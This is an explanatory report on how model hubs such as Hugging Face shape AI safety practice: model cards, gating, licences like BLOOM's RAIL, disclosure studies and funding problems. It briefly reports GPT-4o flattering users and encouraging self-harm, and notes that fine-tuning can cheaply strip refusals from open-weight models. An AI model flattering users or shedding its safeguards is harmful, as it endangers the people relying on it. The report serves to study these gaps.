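# Model hubs and open-source communities as makers of AI safety standards, and who pays for the work

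## Model hubs and who does safety work on them

A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload, find and download AI models and datasets. The largest belongs to Hugging Face, a company that also publishes free software for running and training models. Most of the models and datasets on its hub come from other organisations and from individuals. Because so many developers use it, the hub has become a place where practical safety standards develop, including what a developer should disclose about a model, how to test it, which uses to forbid and which file formats are safe to open. Much of this work is free to use, but it still requires people to do it and someone to pay for it.

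### What a hub holds

A model on a hub is a set of files. The most important files contain the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Datasets are collections of text, images or sound for training and testing models. Hugging Face also hosts demo applications called Spaces, where visitors can try a model in the browser. It stores models, datasets and Spaces in repositories, which are folders that record every change.

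In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), which announced an agreement to buy the company, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the usual figures for the hub's size: more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. The last two look out of date, since Hugging Face itself now lists over 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces. The Chinese news site Guancha, in *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”* (2026), cited a company report that already listed 711,000 datasets at the start of the year. According to the same report, the number of public models grew from 2.43 million to nearly 2.96 million between January and August 2026, a net gain of more than 2,000 a day, which is too many for a staff of ordinary size to inspect by hand.

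The main Chinese hub is ModelScope, which Alibaba and the China Computer Federation started in 2022. It had more than 140,000 models and over 20 million users in January 2026, according to eHangzhou's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026). ModelScope describes itself as neutral and non-profit in its *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026). GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, also hosts some models.

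Publishing a model on Hugging Face takes a few minutes. According to the company's *Sharing* guide, a user opens an account, creates a repository, names it, picks a licence, marks it public or private and adds the files. A single command in the company's Transformers library can do most of this from the program that trained the model. None of the steps involves approval by Hugging Face staff. The model then has a web page with its files, its licence and, if the uploader has written one, a model card, which states what the model is for, how its developers made and tested it, and its known limits.

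Anyone who downloads a model's files can change them and upload the result as a new model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, often a small amount, to change what it does. Quantizing stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and merging combines the weights of several models into one. Uploaders can name the parent model in the card, and the hub then links the two pages, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, an analysis of 1.86 million models on the hub, traced such family trees and found sprawling lineages of very different sizes.

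Alibaba has released more than 460 models under the name Qwen, and Rai (2026) reported over 300,000 derivatives of them. CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, reported 151,448 on Hugging Face alone, 2.6 times the number derived from Meta's models. A flaw in a popular model can therefore appear in many derivatives whose makers never looked for it.

### Open weights, and why nobody can recall them

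Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them that. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open-source model also comes with the data and code, under a licence that puts few or no limits on use. Meta's Llama models are open-weight only. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta publishes the code for running them but not for training them, and attaches restrictive licence terms. Outsiders can run and alter such a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the weights matter most for misuse, because access to them lets someone repurpose a model.

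A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was getting over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down the page and posted a corrected version, but every copy already downloaded would have kept working. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to update safety filters, watch for misuse or cut off a particular user.

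According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from a hub significantly hinders casual bad actors, though a determined person can look for a copy posted elsewhere.

Developers also can't count on their safeguards still working after someone downloads the model. A user who runs it on their own hardware can leave out any filter that is separate from the model. Refusals trained into the weights take more effort to remove, but not much more. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. They add that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Keeping harmful material out of the training data appears to hold up better, and developers have to do that long before they upload the model.

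So the decision that matters most comes before release, and no commonly adopted standard says when or how developers should release advanced models openly. Özcan and colleagues described that gap in July 2025. Work from 2026 finds it still there:

- Governments have named restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for acting on it.
- Casper and colleagues find no standard procedure for testing how a model behaves after someone has tampered with it. They checked the documentation of ten of the most widely downloaded model families of 2025, and only that of gpt-oss reported such a test.
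- Best practices for technical safeguards in general "are not yet established", in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Özcan and colleagues give an example of the result. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its model Claude Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of an updated R1 model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic was already a closed-model developer and general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, but it does show two companies applying very different tests to models of similar ability. This difference matters more as open models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors, gives estimates that open models are only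 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

### The safety work and the people who do it

What developers do have is a body of working practice that has grown up on and around the hubs. It falls into four kinds.

- Documentation is the written record of what a model is for, what went into it and where it fails. The model card is its usual form.
- Evaluation means repeatable tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. It includes leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by their scores on the same tests.
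- Rules on use and removal include licences that forbid listed uses, developers' own acceptable use policies, and a hub's decisions about which models to take down.
- File security concerns the files themselves, whatever the model inside them does. Some formats for storing weights can carry hidden program code that runs when a user opens the file.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A file free of malware can contain a model that explains how to make a poison, and a carefully documented model can still be dangerous. The documentation is also often sparse. Casper and colleagues examined ten model families and found that the developers of only six wrote anything about selecting training data for safety, in some cases no more than three sentences. None mentioned releasing the model in stages. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the developers may have done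 more than they wrote down, but a user who has only the documentation cannot tell whether they did.

Four groups do the work. Hub staff, paid by the hub, write the templates, run the malware scans and handle complaints. Staff at AI developers and other firms contribute during paid hours, as OpenAI's researchers did when they tested gpt-oss for tampering. A company that gives staff time, software or computing instead of money is making an in-kind contribution. Paid contractors are outsiders hired for a defined job, such as a security audit. Unpaid volunteers do the rest. On Hugging Face, for instance, anyone can run a test on someone else's model and submit the score to the model's page.

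A maintainer of an open-source project reviews changes, fixes faults and publishes new versions. Maintainers can come from any of the four groups, and users often don't know which, because the project page looks much the same whether the maintainer earns a full salary for the work or does it in their spare time.

### How a hub makes a standard stick

A hub controls the upload form, the software behind it and the page layout. Although it has no legal power over its users, it can use these to spread a standard through defaults, requirements and visible labels.

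By default, the Transformers library writes the training settings and results into the model card when someone uploads a freshly trained model. Because this takes the uploader no effort, it happens for nearly everyone who uses the library. But the software can record only the information it already has, which includes the number of training steps but not whether the model gives bad medical advice. Defaults can also favour openness over caution, since anyone can access a model on the hub unless its author chooses otherwise.

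Hugging Face could require a model card before making a model public, but it has chosen not to. It tells developers in its course that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". A requirement would cover every upload, but some uploaders would probably submit a blank card and others might move to another hub.

Hubs can restrict downloads through gating, a setting that makes users accept conditions or request access first. The model's author decides whether to gate it, and Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends gating for models with both harmless and harmful uses. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models* guide, users get access as soon as they agree to share their username and email address, unless the author chooses to approve each request by hand. Authors can also ask about a user's employer or purpose. One sample page, Hugging Face's *Request access to My-Gated-Model*,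 requires a certificate in research training, which the author would have to check. With automatic approval, a gate mainly records who downloaded the model and does little to keep anyone out. Authors can revoke a user's access later, which stops further downloads but doesn't remove the files the user already has.

Hubs can label a model's page with information that every visitor sees. Hugging Face displays a model's licence and lets users filter by it. A tag for models unsuitable for some audiences adds a warning that visitors must click past, and a "community" badge marks test scores that outsiders submitted. Labels take little work and leave the choice with the user, but the hub often relies on the uploader to supply them, and an uploader who doesn't want a warning can leave off the tag.

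### Why free shared tools run short of money

Suppose a free tool for testing models costs $150,000 a year to run and saves each of 500 teams $1,000 worth of work a year. Together the teams save $500,000 a year, which is $350,000 more than the tool costs. Yet no team has a reason to pay for it alone, because that team would spend $150,000 to save $1,000.

If the teams split the bill at $300 each, every team comes out $700 ahead. But the tool is free to use, so a team that pays nothing while the others pay comes out $1,000 ahead and adds only about 60 cents to each of the other teams' shares. Every team has the same incentive not to pay, which economists call the free-rider problem. As teams drop out, the share rises, and once fewer than 150 are left, it exceeds the $1,000 that the tool saves each of them.

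Charging for access would solve this problem for an ordinary product, but a safety standard is useful largely because many people follow it, and the teams least willing to pay may be the ones whose models most need testing. If one user is large enough to save $200,000 a year from the tool, it will gladly fund all of it, and will then have a great deal of say over what the tool does and whether it continues. Casper and colleagues see the same difficulty in research on open-weight safety, which they call a collective good that will take collective effort. They judge that private firms currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards.

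Money to build a tool is also easier to find than money to maintain it, because building ends with a launch that a funder can point to. Maintenance has no end date, and changes that the maintainer does not control create more of it. In August 2024, for example, Hugging Face changed how it detects which software library a model uses, and it has since introduced a new format for reporting test results. After changes like these, somebody has to update the tools that relied on the old arrangement. If the testing tool in the example took a $300,000 grant to build, two years of upkeep would cost another $300,000, which the grant would not cover.

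## Model cards on the Hugging Face Hub

A decent model card takes about 40 minutes to write and costs nothing to publish, so it requires less time and money than most safety work on a hub. Hugging Face provides a free template, instructions and a web form. Nearly all of the most popular models now have a card, but the section on risks is often a sentence of boilerplate, and most other models on the Hub have no risk section at all.

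### From a research proposal to a README file

Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and eight co-authors proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every model to come with a card that presents information in a standard order. Model cards are usually compared to nutrition labels on food.

*Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) argues that developers should report results separately for different groups of people. Suppose a speech-recognition model transcribes 950 of 1,000 test recordings correctly, an accuracy of 95%. If 50 of the recordings come from people with a strong regional accent and the model gets 20 of those wrong, its accuracy for them is only 60%, which the overall figure doesn't show.

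Hugging Face adopted the model card format for its own models. It first kept the cards together in the repository of its Transformers library, then moved each card into its model's own repository in December of 2020 or 2021; *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024) gives both dates. Mitchell later joined the company, and in 2022 she wrote its *Model Card Guidebook* with Ezi Ozoani and Marissa Gerchick. The guidebook came with a new template, an annotated version with instructions for filling it in, a form for people who don't program, and a study of how the Hub's users work with cards. Hugging Face therefore paid its own staff to design the standard, but whoever uploads a model is left to write its card.

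### What goes into a card

On the Hub, a card is a text file named README.md. It starts with a header in YAML, a simple format of names and values that software can read, followed by ordinary text for people. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues point out in *Responsible AI in the OSS* that visitors see a blank page if the file is missing.

Since the card itself is optional, so is every field in it. The Hub's software makes use of the header and simply displays the text. The main fields are these:

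| Field | Where it goes | What the Hub's software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Header | Displays it and lets users filter by it |
| Task, such as translation | Header | Lists the model under that task |
| Software library | Header | Helps other programs load the model |
| Training datasets | Header | Shows them on the model's page |
| Parent model | Header | Links the two models' pages |
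| Test results | Header | Makes the scores available in a structured form |
| Intended uses | Text | Displays it |
| Training and evaluation | Text | Displays it |
| Bias, risks and limitations | Text | Displays it |

This arrangement makes safety information harder to search for than other details. A user can filter for translation models under a particular licence, but there is no comparable field for whether the developer tested a model for misuse. The nearest equivalent in the header is the voluntary tag for models unsuitable for some audiences. To find out more, users have to read the cards one at a time.

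An invented example shows how much the text can vary. Suppose someone fine-tunes a small language model to rewrite hospital letters in plain English for patients. The header might look like this:

```yaml
license: apache-2.0
language: en
pipeline_tag: text-generation
library_name: transformers
base_model: example-lab/general-3b
datasets: example-user/hospital-letters
```

Under the template's heading for bias, risks and limitations, a weak entry would be:

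> This model may generate inaccurate or offensive text. Please use it responsibly.

A strong entry for the same model would be:

> We ran the model on 200 letters that state a drug dose. It changed the dose in 7 of them, mostly where a letter lists two drugs. We also asked both this version and the parent model for a forged prescription in 100 ways. The parent model refused 96 times and this version refused 71. We have not tested letters in languages other than English. Users should check every dose against the original before a patient sees the letter.

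The weak entry would fit almost any language model. A hospital reading the strong one learns that about one letter in 30 would go out with the wrong dose, and that the fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. But writing the strong entry required someone to check 400 outputs, which takes much longer than 40 minutes.

Some model cards do document bias well. *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a DistilBERT model that labels text as positive or negative. Its developers tested it on a neutral sentence about where a film was shot and published the results in the card. The model assigned the sentence a 0.89 probability of being positive when the country was France and 0.08 when it was Afghanistan.

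### What the 500 most popular models disclose

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed recent count of safety information in popular models' cards in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They searched for words about safety in the documentation of the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a card, 376 (75.2%) had what the paper calls safety-specific fields, 85% had an explicit licence, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

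The search terms fall into 12 risk categories, which Chae and colleagues took from guidance on generative AI by NIST, the US standards institute. The search found terms from the information security category for 288 models, from the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons category for 256, and from the harmful bias category for 183.

The appendix suggests that fewer than half of popular models come with a discussion of weapons of mass destruction, because the CBRN list also matches unrelated text. It includes "capabilit*", which matches any word starting with those letters, so a card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" counts. Other categories have the same problem. "Offensive" and "availability" count towards information security, "synthetic", as in synthetic training data, counts towards obscene and abusive content, and instructions for setting up a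 Python environment count towards environmental impact.

On this method, the weak entry for the hospital-letter model scores one match, for "offensive", and the strong entry scores none. (The template's heading would give each of them another, for "bias".)

A keyword count still gives a useful upper limit on how many cards have a standard risk section, because the heading of such a section would almost certainly match. If the 75.2% comes from the same matching, as it seems to, then at least about a quarter of the most popular models on the Hub came with no safety information of the usual kind. The number of matches also varied by developer. Cards from Meta and Google had many and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few, and each developer's cards tended to use similar wording.

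But a keyword count doesn't show whether the developer ran any tests, how good the tests were or whether the text is true. Chae and colleagues judge, without giving a figure, that safety sections frequently rely on broad disclaimers and don't name the tests, the failures observed or the kind of attack that defeated the safeguards. They also accept that developers have a reason to present their models favourably, and that some may disclose things mainly to look safe.

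Their most quoted result will probably be that a model's popularity is unrelated to how well it is documented. They plotted each model's downloads against its number of keyword matches and fitted several kinds of curve. In every case R² was below 0.01, so downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in matches. Widely used DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models appeared among both the thinly and the thoroughly documented.

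Other researchers have found the opposite. *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, by Jones, Jiang and colleagues, reports a strong correlation between the quality of a model's documentation and its popularity. *Learning From the Best*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (November 2026), compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. The groups overlap a lot, though. If you picked one model at random from each, the popular one would have the longer card roughly 65% of the time.

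These results can be reconciled. All 500 models in the January sample were at the very top of the Hub, so that sample could not show a difference between popular and obscure models. The studies also measured different things. The popular cards in the larger comparison had more code examples and more links to papers and to GitHub, which help people get a model running. None of the 31 features that Wu and colleagues recorded was about risk. Popular models therefore tend to have longer and more practical cards, but these studies provide little evidence that popularity leads developers to write more about safety.

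### Why the whole Hub looks worse

Most models on the Hub have hardly any users. Pepe and colleagues collected data on 159,132 models in February 2023 and found that the median model had no downloads, while the most popular had 47 million. Any sample of heavily downloaded models therefore leaves out nearly all the models on the Hub.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the Hub in October 2022, or 43%, had cards, and that these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports a similar share of models with cards for July 2022, with 21,902 non-empty cards for 55,280 models, or about 40%.

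Popular models also have fuller cards. Of all the cards Liang and colleagues examined, 17.4% had a section on limitations, compared with 39% among the top 100. For evaluation sections, the shares were 15.4% and 47%. The gap is even wider for datasets, which have their own cards. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang (2024) found that 86% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

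A likely reason is that many popular models come from companies and research groups with staff to write documentation and a reputation to protect. Chakraborti and colleagues looked at 456,545 usable models on the Hub in June 2024 and found that individuals had contributed 87.6% of them. Only 2.2% of the models had documented risks or limitations, and 15.9% had any evaluation. Bigger teams were more likely to document risks, and developers who reported an evaluation had about two and a half times the odds of doing so. However, among 789 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, those with better scores were less likely to have documented risks.

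The 2.2% is lower than earlier estimates partly because Chakraborti and colleagues excluded placeholder text. Some training software creates a card automatically and writes "More information needed" under each heading. A program that checks only for headings will count such a card as complete.

| Study | Date of data | Models | Result for risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 with a card | 17.4% have a limitations section |
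| Pepe and colleagues | February 2023 | 389 heavily downloaded | 18% describe possible bias |
| Schölzel | September 2023 | Models with at least 3 likes | 15–20% of cards have a risk, bias or safety heading |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | 2.2% have real text about risks |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded | 75.2% have safety-specific fields |

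The table does not show a trend, because each row has a different sample and a different test. For the second row, Pepe and colleagues used software to check the tags of all 159,132 models, and found that 14% named a training dataset and 32% a licence. Software could not reliably judge whether a card discussed bias, so they read 389 cards themselves, with two people assessing each one. They chose the most downloaded models for each type of task, because they saw little value in knowing how well unused models are documented. That is sensible, but it means that the 5% margin of error they give for a sample of that size does not apply to the Hub as a whole. The sample also included 62 models trained by reinforcement learning, mostly with only a few hundred downloads each, and none of their cards described any bias.

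Two studies offer better ways to look for change over time. Schölzel followed cards over three years and found that the share with a risk section rose from 10% to between 15% and 20%. In a preliminary check, he also found that people rarely update a finished card, so better templates mostly help new models. Nardone, Canfora and Di Penta, who helped write the 2023 study, compared 2023 with 2024 in *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use* (2026). They found that models still came with little information about their training data, possible biases and licences.

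The parts of model cards that software can fill in have improved most. By late 2022, the share of cards with a training section was rising by 0.2 percentage points a week, while most other sections were becoming less common. Only 2% of cards had a section on environmental impact, and automatic training tools had apparently written 85% of those. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) reported a similar pattern. It used a program to turn the public information on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into a standard inventory. The fields that the format requires were always present, but those for limitations and safety risks were often sparse or empty because the program lacked the information to fill them.

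### Whether a better card brings more users

Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards attract users, which would give uploaders a selfish reason to write them. They chose 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models, each with either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research, wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes apiece. For comparison, the researchers picked 92 similar models at random and left them unchanged.

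They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards went up, scaling each model's figures to its own starting level so that the largest models would not swamp the rest. The estimated effect of a card is the change in the treated group minus the change in the comparison group:

$$\text{effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

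Here $T$ and $C$ are the average scaled downloads of the models with and without new cards. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a busy month on the Hub.

The cards were added in two batches, a week apart, and the results differed. In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2% (interval −1.5% to 5.9%) and the comparison group's rose by 2.4%, so the estimated effect was about zero.

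Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because the cards went up in the weeks of 7 and 14 November 2022 and Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both batches. With groups this small, chance seems at least as good an explanation. The experiment leaves open the possibility that a good card brings more users, but uploaders can't count on it. It also measured only downloads, not whether people who read the new cards used the models more safely.

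Schölzel found that models had about 20 more likes when their cards had a risk section, after allowing for fixed differences between models. He warns against reading this as cause and effect, since a developer whose model becomes popular has more reason to improve the card.

Users don't seem to put much public pressure on uploaders for safety information either. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads about 38 well-known models on the Hub. Access and licensing came up 137 times, documentation and tutorials 72 times, and bias and moderation 4 times. These counts probably understate users' interest in safety, because people mostly post when they can't get a model to work. Hugging Face's own user research did find demand for information about risks.

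### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card with much more specific questions. Three of its parts go well beyond most model cards.

On the model card, the developer would name the parent model and any other model that influenced the new one, even if no weights passed between them. For example, a small model trained on answers from a larger commercial one can pick up the larger model's behavior, including which topics it refuses to discuss. A user who sees only the parent model's name would not know where that behavior came from. The developer would also state what share of the training data came from such sources, if known.

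Another part covers the source of the model's alignment training, which is meant to make the model helpful and keep it from doing harm. The developer would list each stage and state whether the feedback came from people or from another AI model. If it came from an AI model, the developer would name that model and say how much of the feedback people had checked.

The most demanding part covers behaviour under attack. Developers would report how the model responds when someone makes a harmful request directly, rewords it, puts it in a story or builds up to it over several messages. They would give the size of the test set, the date and who or what judged the answers. Since anyone can modify an open-weight model, they would also report how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards. Someone who later fine-tunes the model could refer to the original model's card, but would have to rerun the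 safety tests after any significant change.

These are good questions, and the strong entry for the hospital-letter model would answer several of them. The obvious objection is that answering them takes a lot of work. Chae and colleagues discuss the general case against compulsory disclosure, including research that found nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people and impose costs on everyone. They reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers, who can make better use of them, and that governments may impose something more burdensome if voluntary disclosure stays poor. They also say they tried to keep the template's level of detail reasonable.

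That addresses the concern about readers better than the concern about writers. Chakraborti and colleagues note that Hugging Face's instructions for an ordinary card already divide the work among developers, social-impact experts and managers, and that doing it all can overwhelm one person working alone. Some people also upload very many models. By 2023, one account, TheBloke, had published so many compressed versions of other people's language models that Schölzel left it out of his analysis.

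The Hub has been growing by more than 2,000 models a day. At 40 minutes each, writing ordinary cards for all of them would take over 1,300 hours a day, or roughly 170 people working full days, weekends included. Running attack tests on every model would take far more work, which would be wasted on models that nobody downloads.

Asking different uploaders for different amounts of work would make more sense. Naming a parent model takes one line in the header, so everyone could reasonably do it. Attack tests could be expected mainly from developers of very capable or very widely used models, most of whom have paid staff. Chae and colleagues similarly suggest requirements that rise with a model's capability and risk. They add that hubs could reward good documentation with badges or a better place in search results. Chakraborti and colleagues would give small teams a short list of priorities and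 simpler testing tools.

### What the law requires

During negotiations over the EU's AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of large general models regulate themselves through model cards, according to Schölzel. The EU made documentation a legal duty instead. According to a 2026 paper by Chae and colleagues, since 2 August 2025 the Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) to give documentation to companies that want to build those models into their own products. A provider can meet this duty by following an official code of practice, which includes a form much like a model card.

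Most models on the Hub fall outside this duty. A model that only sorts film reviews, for example, is not general-purpose. Even a general-purpose model is exempt if its developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use. Chae and colleagues point out that a model card can often supply that information, so writing one may help a developer qualify for the exemption.

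The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once a model's training has taken more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The exemption also excludes open-weight models whose licences do not count as free and open-source. A developer who adds a list of forbidden uses to a licence may therefore owe more documentation than one who releases the same model with no restrictions.

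California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer qualifies as large only if it has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and has annual revenue above $500 million. According to Chae and colleagues, only a few closed models were known or expected to have passed the computing threshold, so the law does not cover most open-weight models. It places no obligations on a student who fine-tunes a model at home and uploads it with a blank model card.

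## BLOOM and the licences that forbid harmful uses

In 2022 BigScience, a research workshop made up mostly of volunteers, wrote a special licence for BLOOM, the large language model it had trained, to try to forbid harmful uses. Developers can use a model card to warn against such uses, but not to forbid them. The licence was a responsible AI licence, or RAIL, which lets people use, change and share a model, but not for a list of harmful purposes. Many developers have since adopted similar terms, but most popular models still come without them, and people who build on a model with such terms often don't carry them over.

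### Volunteers and a public supercomputer

BigScience grew out of conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI and IDRIS are French public computing organisations; GENCI built the Jean Zay supercomputer and IDRIS runs it. The three wanted researchers outside the big companies to be able to build and study a model as large as those the companies were training privately. According to BigScience's timeline, in February 2021 the group applied for 5 million hours of processor time.

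More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, traced direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them. Participants formed 30 working groups, which covered law and ethics as well as engineering. Their model has 176 billion parameters and handles 46 human languages and 13 programming languages (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022). Training took 1,082,990 hours of computation, according to GENCI's *Bloom* (2022).

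French taxpayers paid for the computing through a grant that BigScience's announcement, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2022), valued at an estimated €3 million. A *Nature* article quoted in McCarty's mailing-list post *BLOOM* (2022) gave a higher figure of $7 million. The project's draft model card originally put the cost of training at $7–15 million, but a correction by the user teven, *Training cost estimate*, lowered it to $2–5 million, including preliminary experiments. The €3 million figure fits the corrected range.

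None of this money went on wages. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it had no way to pay contributors or cover expenses other than computing. BLOOM's model card, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), describes all collaborators as either volunteers or people who have "an agreement with their employer". Only 24 people answered a survey at the end, and most of them had joined without explicit pay. If each of the 365 traced contributors gave just two weeks, their work would total about 14 years of one person's time, which no estimate of BLOOM's cost would include.

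Hugging Face paid two employees to work as programme managers, one full-time and one part-time, and added resources when the volunteers' slow, consensus-based process ran up against a deadline. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without this help. They also defend the informal set-up because it let people with jobs in industry join without a formal approval process.

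### What the licence allows and forbids

In 2020, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues had already argued in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* that developers should use licences to put legally enforceable conditions on how people use AI software. The RAIL Initiative, a group that promotes such licences, says in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* that it worked with BigScience on BLOOM's licence.

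The text, dated 19 May 2022, is available in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*. It lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute BLOOM free of charge, or offer it as an online service. BigScience claims no rights in what the model writes. In return, users agree to avoid 13 uses:

- breaking the law, or exploiting or harming minors;
- spreading provably false information to harm others, spreading personal information that could harm someone, defaming or harassing people, impersonating them, or publishing machine-written text without disclosing that a machine wrote it;
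- making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, or discriminating against people because of a protected characteristic or because of their social behaviour or personality;
- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results, or producing information for use in courts, policing, immigration or asylum cases.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that BigScience based the licence's list of forbidden uses on BLOOM's model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft EU AI Act. The list has no clause on weapons or malware, so only the general ban on illegal use covers them.

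Some clauses also forbid harmless or useful work. If the hospital-letter model from the previous section had been built on BLOOM, it could well have broken the rule on medical results, however carefully its developer had tested it. The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* suggests that a developer who has fixed a model's limitations should ask the licensor for separate permission. But BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", whose organised work largely ended eight days after the date on the licence.

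In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion opened by yjernite, a researcher who worked on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text objected to the rule on disclosing machine-written text. Hiding a message this way is pointless if the text has to carry a label. A later version of the licence, written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, dropped this rule and the one on impersonation.

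### How the restrictions pass to the next model

Anyone who shares BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in whatever agreement covers the model they share. They must also tell the next users about the restrictions, require them to comply and give them a copy of the licence. The licence defines derived models broadly, to include both fine-tuned versions and separate models trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly.

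Suppose a housing charity fine-tunes BLOOM to draft letters to landlords and uploads the result. It copies the 13 restrictions into its own licence, attaches BLOOM's licence and marks the files it has changed. The clause thus places people who download the charity's model under the same restrictions as people who download BLOOM.

A student then has the charity's model write 50,000 letters and uses them to train a much smaller model that writes similar letters and runs on a phone. The small model is a derivative even though it copies no weights from the charity's model. The student doesn't realise this and uploads it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use. A clinic finds the small model, reads the Apache licence and builds an app that explains blood test results to patients. BLOOM's licence forbids this, but the clinic couldn't learn that from the small model's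 page.

The student has broken the terms, but it is unclear who could enforce them. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, examined the same wording in the general-purpose licence that BigScience adapted from BLOOM's. He points out that developers have to make the restrictions enforceable, which is different from having to enforce them. He could not tell whether the original developer, the developer in the middle or a person harmed by the misuse could sue. He thinks a stronger licence would specify this and require developers to report suspected violations up the chain.

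Restrictions also tend to disappear when someone builds an application on a model. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains running from a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. Among chains with a known licence at every stage, developers kept a model's AI-specific licence in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, and replaced it with a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 in 77.9%. For StarCoder, a code-writing model from BigScience's successor project BigCode, 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped the model's terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), an earlier study by Jewitt, Li and colleagues with a different sample, found that only 0.4% of such steps kept an AI-specific licence.

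These figures probably overstate how often developers break the rules, because both studies compared licence labels. Many applications contain only code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, and a developer can put a permissive licence on that code without claiming it covers the model. But someone who uses the application may never see the model's page, so the restrictions are still easy to miss. Neither study measured the step from one model to another, where the student made the mistake.

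### How many models have use limits

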